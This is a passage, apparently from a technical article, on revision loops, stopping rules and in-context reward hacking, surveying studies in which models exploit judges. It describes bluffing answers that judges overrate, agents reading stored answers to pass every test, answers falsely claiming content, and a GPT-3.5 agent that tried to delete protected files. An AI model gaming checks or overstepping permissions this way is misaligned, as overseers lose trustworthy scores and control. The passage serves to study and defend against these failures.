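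The system can detect unchanged text quickly by having the model check the old answer in blocks of 32 tokens and start writing only after the first difference. Confirming an unchanged answer of 512 tokens this way takes 17 successive steps, instead of the 513 needed to write it again token by token. This shortens the wait but barely changes the amount of computation.

On the mathematics test MATH500, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 84.6% with this method, but only 81.5% when the system stopped after the first four answers had settled. Across the mathematics tests, revising the first answers added at most 2.5 points, while the new attempts added 3 to 6.

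Bilal and colleagues counted all computation, including rereading and discarded work. Given the same amount of computation, the method matched ordinary majority voting on three of five mathematics tests and was up to 7.3 points worse on the other two. On a subset of MATH500, it took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for majority voting. But both methods worked on only four answers at a time, which slowed majority voting because it generates many answers. Voting might well be faster with more hardware. When both methods were limited to the same number of successive steps, they were equally accurate, and voting used less than half as much computation.

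To find out when revision was a good use of the compute budget, Bilal and colleagues subtracted the share of revisions that made a right answer wrong from the share that corrected a wrong one. Their method beat majority voting by 1.3 points on average when the difference was above 0.25%, but lost to it by 8.7 points when the difference was negative. A developer can measure this difference on a few hundred problems with known answers before adding revision to a product.

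### When to stop

If a program can score each version, the loop should continue only while another round is likely to be worth its cost. Let $x_t$ be the best score so far on a scale from 0 to 1, $\beta$ the value of a perfect score and $c$ the cost of a round. The rule is to continue while

$$\beta \; \mathbb{E}\big[x_{t+1} - x_t \mid x_t\big] > c$$

Suppose a perfect program is worth 20 cents more than a useless one and a round costs 1 cent. Another round is then worth running only if it raises the score by more than 0.05 on average.

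Hammar and colleagues estimated these gains from ten rounds of revision on 50 programming tasks. The score combined correctness, running time and memory use, and the system always kept the best program so far. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, and the expected gain shrank as the score rose. Under these conditions, the rule reduces to stopping once the score reaches a threshold. Looking one round ahead is enough, because the best score can't fall and later rounds aren't expected to gain more than the next one. The researchers report that this rule was considerably more efficient than earlier stopping rules. The threshold depends on the model and the kind of task, so a developer needs data from similar tasks to set it.

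Many texts have no such score, but the system can measure how much each revision changes them. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine learning papers ten times each. They counted a text as settled when two revisions in a row each changed less than 2% of it and altered its length by less than 3%. All 50 abstracts settled, on average after 1.4 revisions without randomness and 2.4 with the usual amount. Confirming that a text has settled takes two small revisions, so in practice the loop ends after about three or four.

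Gemini 3.5 Flash, used as the judge, rated the tenth version better than both the original and the first revision for all ten abstracts in a sample. That supports revising more than once, though not necessarily ten times. The task was mostly about style, with instructions to preserve every claim and number, and a text full of errors can stop changing just as quickly as an accurate one.

For questions with a short final answer, Bilal and colleagues also tried ending revision as soon as that answer stayed the same, even if the reasoning had changed. On one set of olympiad problems, this was 2.2 points more accurate than waiting for identical text, and on two easier sets the two methods scored within a point of each other. Stopping this way frees computation for new attempts earlier, but it increased the number of successive steps by 9% to 29%.

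Majority voting can stop once more answers are unlikely to change the winner. Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model*, trained a small neural network to decide after each batch whether to stop or to request one, two or four more answers. It uses only the number of answers so far and how the votes are distributed. Its total reward is

$$\pm 1 - \lambda_{\text{wait}} \times \text{rounds} - \lambda_{\text{compute}} \times \text{answers}$$

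where the first term is $+1$ if the current winner is the one that 32 answers would produce, and $-1$ otherwise. The two weights $\lambda$ let developers decide how much delay and computation matter. The table gives averages over three mathematics competitions for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 answers | 54.8% | 32 | 1 |
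| One at a time until the winner is statistically secure | 54.8% | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Batches until all answers in a batch agree | 54.4% | 20.3 | 4.1 |
| Trained controller | 54.6% | 10.9 | 2.8 |

The controller avoided generating two thirds of the answers with almost no loss of accuracy. It can't help with a question on which most answers are wrong, because it was trained to predict the result of the full vote, not the correct answer. If only delay matters and hardware is plentiful, generating all 32 answers at once is still fastest.

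Without a usable signal, a developer has to set a fixed limit, and a suitable limit depends on the task. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests of repeated submission, three or four submissions achieved 90% of the possible gain on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13. TerminalBench took 5 when the models were told whether each submission was right and 14 when they weren't. The researchers also ended a run when a judge found three equivalent answers in a row. On the first three benchmarks, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs ended this way rather than by running out of tokens.

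The system should have a finished answer to return, whatever ends the loop. In SELF-POT, V4.1 Flash failed one programming problem because its critique used up the whole allowance and the system discarded a correct first program. Agents need more care because going back to an earlier answer doesn't undo an action. The results don't support having agents review their own work at fixed intervals, and a failed command or test is probably a better reason for them to stop and reconsider.

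## How loops come to optimise the wrong thing

A stopping rule based on a score does not work if the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and a loop that keeps the highest-scoring answers keeps both kinds. The longer the loop searches, the more likely it is to find answers that the judge overrates. This can happen even when the model's weights are fixed, in which case researchers call it in-context reward hacking.

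### A judge with one blind spot

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are ordinary, with a true quality of 0.5, and 28% are good, with a quality of 0.9. The other 2% are bluffs, with a quality of 0.1, which claim to be complete and correct but contain almost nothing. The judge scores ordinary and good answers correctly but gives every bluff a perfect 1.0.

Best-of-$N$ selection returns a bluff whenever the $N$ answers include one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.98^N$. For revision, suppose each round turns half of the ordinary answers into good ones and a tenth of the good ones into bluffs. Bluffs stay unchanged because the judge flags no problems in them. For training, the table uses the ideal RLHF policy, where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for drift.

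| Method | Judge's score | True quality | Bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.62 | 0.60 | 2% |
| Best of 8 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 15% |
| Best of 64 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 2 revisions | 0.84 | 0.74 | 11% |
| 10 revisions | 0.96 | 0.42 | 60% |
| Training, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.90 | 0.76 | 16% |
| Training, $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.99 | 0.17 | 91% |

Each method improves answers at first and then makes them worse, while the judge's score rises throughout. Selection can only return bluffs that the model already writes, so if bluffs made up 0.01% of answers instead of 2%, the best of 64 would be a bluff less than 1% of the time. Revision can produce bluffs even if they were rare at first, because the feedback steers the writer towards them. Training makes bluffs the model's normal first answer for every user.

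If the judge added 0.1 to every score, the error would be harmless because the ranking and the selected answers would stay the same. Wahi argues from this that it matters more which answers an error affects than how large the error is, and that none of selection, saved prompts or training is always the safest method. In Wahi's example, five possible answers have an average quality of 0.31. When the score overrated two rare answers, selection raised quality to 0.68 at first, but quality fell towards 0.10 with more samples. A more restricted method, meant to resemble a prompt change, ended at 0.60. When the score instead overrated the most common answer, the restricted method made that answer even more common, and quality fell to 0.04. Staying close to the original model is therefore safe only if the score is accurate for the answers that model usually gives.

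In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested which of a judge's errors a policy exploits first. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to produce 14 kinds of worthless answer at different rates, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". They then trained it on mathematics problems with a judge as the only source of reward. Before this training, they multiplied how often the model produced each kind by how often the judge accepted it. At 256 answers per training step, a kind that makes up 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step, compared with 2.3 for a kind that makes up 1% and passes 90% of the time.

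In the main experiment, a worthless answer spread in 12 runs. The first to spread had the highest product in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Developers could calculate this product before training to find the most urgent flaw. It doesn't predict what happens later, because an answer that the judge accepts more often can replace the first one. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where honest answers seldom earn a reward. Without the deliberate fine-tuning, the model almost never wrote worthless answers, and none spread within 300 steps.

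### Essays that pleased only the judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's ratings with human scores during a revision loop. The loop started with 23 college application essays written by people. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both writer and judge, with different prompts. In each of five rounds, the judge rated the essay from 1 to 10 and gave advice, and the writer rewrote it.

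They also varied how much history the writer and the judge saw. Each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 series of essays per model. Three people scored each version using the same rubric as the judge. No grader saw two versions from the same series, so nobody could reward an essay just for having changed.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's ratings rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Human scores kept improving only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. GPT-4's ratings were also inflated, but human scores rose again in the later rounds.

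The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when GPT-3.5's writer and judge roles were given the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when the numbers differed. With equal numbers, the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. A copy of the judge that scored each essay in isolation gave scores similar to the human ones. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared context leads the writer and the judge to misread the rubric in the same way.

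The experiment doesn't show whether giving the judge a fresh context would keep its scores accurate when the writer revises to please it, because the copy that read the essays separately never advised the writer. With only 23 essays, the experiment could also have missed a smaller gap in the other combinations.

Later work confirms that a judge's history can distort its scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, a note described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which was actually a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven models gave lower scores when they saw the note, unlike the judge in the essay experiment, which history made too generous. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.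 In the case the researchers tested, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to disregard the note reduced the effect.

A fresh context may still add little when the task is to find errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends opening a new session that contains only the finished work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) re-examined data from that paper's experiment, which covered 30 pieces of work with 150 known errors. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that was not significant.

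Giving a judge a fresh context also doesn't remove its permanent blind spots. The judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiment had no history of earlier attempts, but the policy still exploited them.

### Side effects that nobody scored

A score can also be accurate but leave something out. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan and others, 2024) studied this in loops that act on the world. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of its results. When GPT-4 repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement, the tweets became more toxic. In another task, a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete its assignment.

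Language models stood in for the tweets' readers, so the experiment doesn't measure how real people would have reacted. It also differs from the essay experiment, where the judge overrated the quality it was supposed to measure. Here, the tweets may really have become more engaging, and the harm was to something the score didn't measure. GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 was similar, since users did like it.

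Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet task with four models. Toxicity increased over the rounds in 55% of GPT-3.5's runs, 76% of GPT-4's, 69% of Qwen2.5-72B's and 85% of Llama-3.1-405B's. Random changes alone would produce an increase in about half of the runs, so the GPT-3.5 figure is weak evidence on its own. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on this task, although it had done better with the essays. A stronger model may be better both at judging essays and at finding the provocative wording that attracts attention.

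Wan and colleagues' remedy, LCO, has the model list three to five safety rules before it starts. The system then generates several candidates, combines and alters them, and selects partly for safety. This reduced GPT-4's figure from 76% to 37%. The selection used a toxicity score, so the result mainly shows that the loop can avoid a harm once the score includes it.

Anticipating the harm is harder. In simulated tasks with tools, where the risks included privacy leaks and financial loss, LCO reduced the share of runs in which GPT-4 behaved unsafely from 22% to 7%. GPT-4 also decided what counted as unsafe, so these figures would omit any harm it didn't recognise. Checking only the outcome isn't enough either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that this leaves an agent's intermediate steps unconstrained.

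### The prompt that improved by losing its rubric

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of running loops that revised prompts for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. In an early version of one loop, a judge rated code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the judge's prompt to bring the ratings closer to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without any ratings, and the software filled in a 3 wherever a rating was missing. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the original judge's frequent 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop adopted the rewrite, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

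In another loop, the judge favoured explanations that contained certain terms. The optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at identifying defects.

Wrong labels caused a different problem when a software bug marked some contracts as compliant even though they lacked required tax clauses. The loop counted the agent's correct warnings as mistakes and removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The wrong labels therefore made the agent worse, whereas in a single evaluation they would only have made its score wrong.

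Wahi first tried to repair the code judge by rewriting its rubric, but after four rounds, exact agreement with the reference scores had fallen from 46.3% to 42.6%. Requiring the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score then raised agreement to 51.9%. The test covered only 54 code repositories, and the best version agreed on 28 of them, compared with 25 for the original. A model had also produced 39 of the reference scores, so the test mostly measured agreement with another model.

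Wahi's later system runs fixed checks on every proposed change, and a language model can't override them. The checks limit the number of edits, reject instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output format still works. The format check would have stopped the empty prompt with almost no computation, but not the favoured terms, because the prompt that added them was valid text in the right format.

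Over about 50 rounds, the system intervened 13 times. In six of these cases, a change passed both the fixed checks and a language model's review but lowered the measured pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system undid these changes only after rerunning the whole evaluation. Fixed checks are reliable for the faults they cover, but developers have to anticipate those faults.

A check that runs code can also contain errors. *COBALT* (2026) gave coding models incorrect test cases as feedback and found many instances of in-context reward hacking even in recent models. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

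**Held-out cases.** Another safeguard is to test each change on cases the optimiser never sees. In Wahi's largest set of 100 contracts, one optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this evidence that the improvement generalised. But the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged set sometimes changed the result by one case. Most of the other held-out sets had only four to eight cases.

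Testing a prompt on held-out cases can reveal that it overfits its training examples, but not that the judge is flawed if the same judge grades those cases. The explanations with the favoured terms would have passed on the held-out cases too, and the labelling bug could have affected both sets.

Reuse also makes a test set less informative. With 20 cases and a true accuracy of 50%, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 11 points in either direction. If a loop tried 20 equally good prompts and their results were independent, the highest-scoring prompt would appear about 20 points better than average. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) demonstrates this problem using a loop that proposed and accepted changes based on the same 20 examples. The average gain on those examples reached 24.4 points, but the gain on 100 separate test cases was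 smaller.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) limits the damage from reusing a benchmark by telling the optimiser only whether the system accepted each change. Ten decisions can produce at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different histories, so a statistical test can be made strict enough to account for all of them. According to the paper, reusing benchmarks often causes less overfitting in practice than worst-case theory predicts. Even a perfect statistical test can only show that the score has improved.

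Some of Wahi's agents could read files that included stored answers. They passed all 47 cases in one set, while the same agent without file access passed 68.1%. One case happened to be impossible to pass honestly because its reference answer was absurd, a single full stop marked as a fatal violation. Wahi now plants impossible cases deliberately and investigates any perfect score. This can expose a leak that nobody anticipated, but it can miss an agent that copied only some of the answers, and it can't detect one that has merely learned what the judge likes.

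### Known answers and the late collapse

Training against a judge can look successful for a long time before it fails. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The same model, with its current weights, judged each solution. It received the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes".

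Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as when training with the real answers. When the researchers continued training far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others included a claim that it was the only logical conclusion.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four different judge models. This made the reward smoother, but the same collapse followed, because the policy learned to produce empty phrases that most of the judges accepted. Averaging helps against errors that the judges don't share. Refreshing the judges between rounds could correct some shared errors, though the policy may then learn to exploit new ones.

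Putting the correct answer in the judge's prompt for a fraction of the evaluations worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training when 10% of evaluations included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did.

The logarithm may help explain why so few were enough. Suppose the judge's probability of saying "Yes" is 0.90 for an honest, correct solution and 0.99 for a persuasive wrong one. The wrong solution then earns

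$$\log 0.99 - \log 0.90 \approx 0.10$$

more than the honest one. If the judge has the correct answer, the probability for the wrong solution might fall to 0.001, and it earns 6.8 less than the honest one. Persuasive wrong solutions then lose on average once known answers make up more than about 1.4% of evaluations.

This calculation assumes that the policy can't tell which problems have known answers. In the experiment, those answers appeared only in the judge's prompt. If developers had answers only for one recognisable type of problem, the model could learn to be honest on those problems and persuasive on the rest, much as Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to treat susceptible users differently. Stopping training early also prevents the collapse, but developers need known answers to tell when accuracy has peaked.

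### What a rubric leaves out

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so developers grade outputs against a list of criteria called a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways this can fail. A judge can apply the rubric wrongly, or the rubric can be incomplete.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked the results. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had credited for the first time since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.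 The weak judge often accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or just touched on the right topic.

The stronger judge couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. The panel compared the model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with that judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

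The training before reinforcement learning can make such problems more likely. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to write answers that maximise the rubric score, then trained a student model to imitate them. After reinforcement learning, many of the student's answers described how well they met the requirements instead of meeting them. One answer to a physics problem claimed to contain a full derivation of at least 7,000 words, and the judge gave it full marks.

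When Wang and colleagues told the same judge to ignore such claims and regraded the suspicious answers, the student's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second student had instead learned from the teacher's token probabilities on its own answers before reinforcement learning, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a flaw has to appear in the model's answers before training can reinforce it. The first student may have picked up the claims from the teacher's answers. Removing the instruction to maximise the score in a separate run didn't solve the problem. The student learned to write outlines, and the judge gave credit for content that wasn't there.
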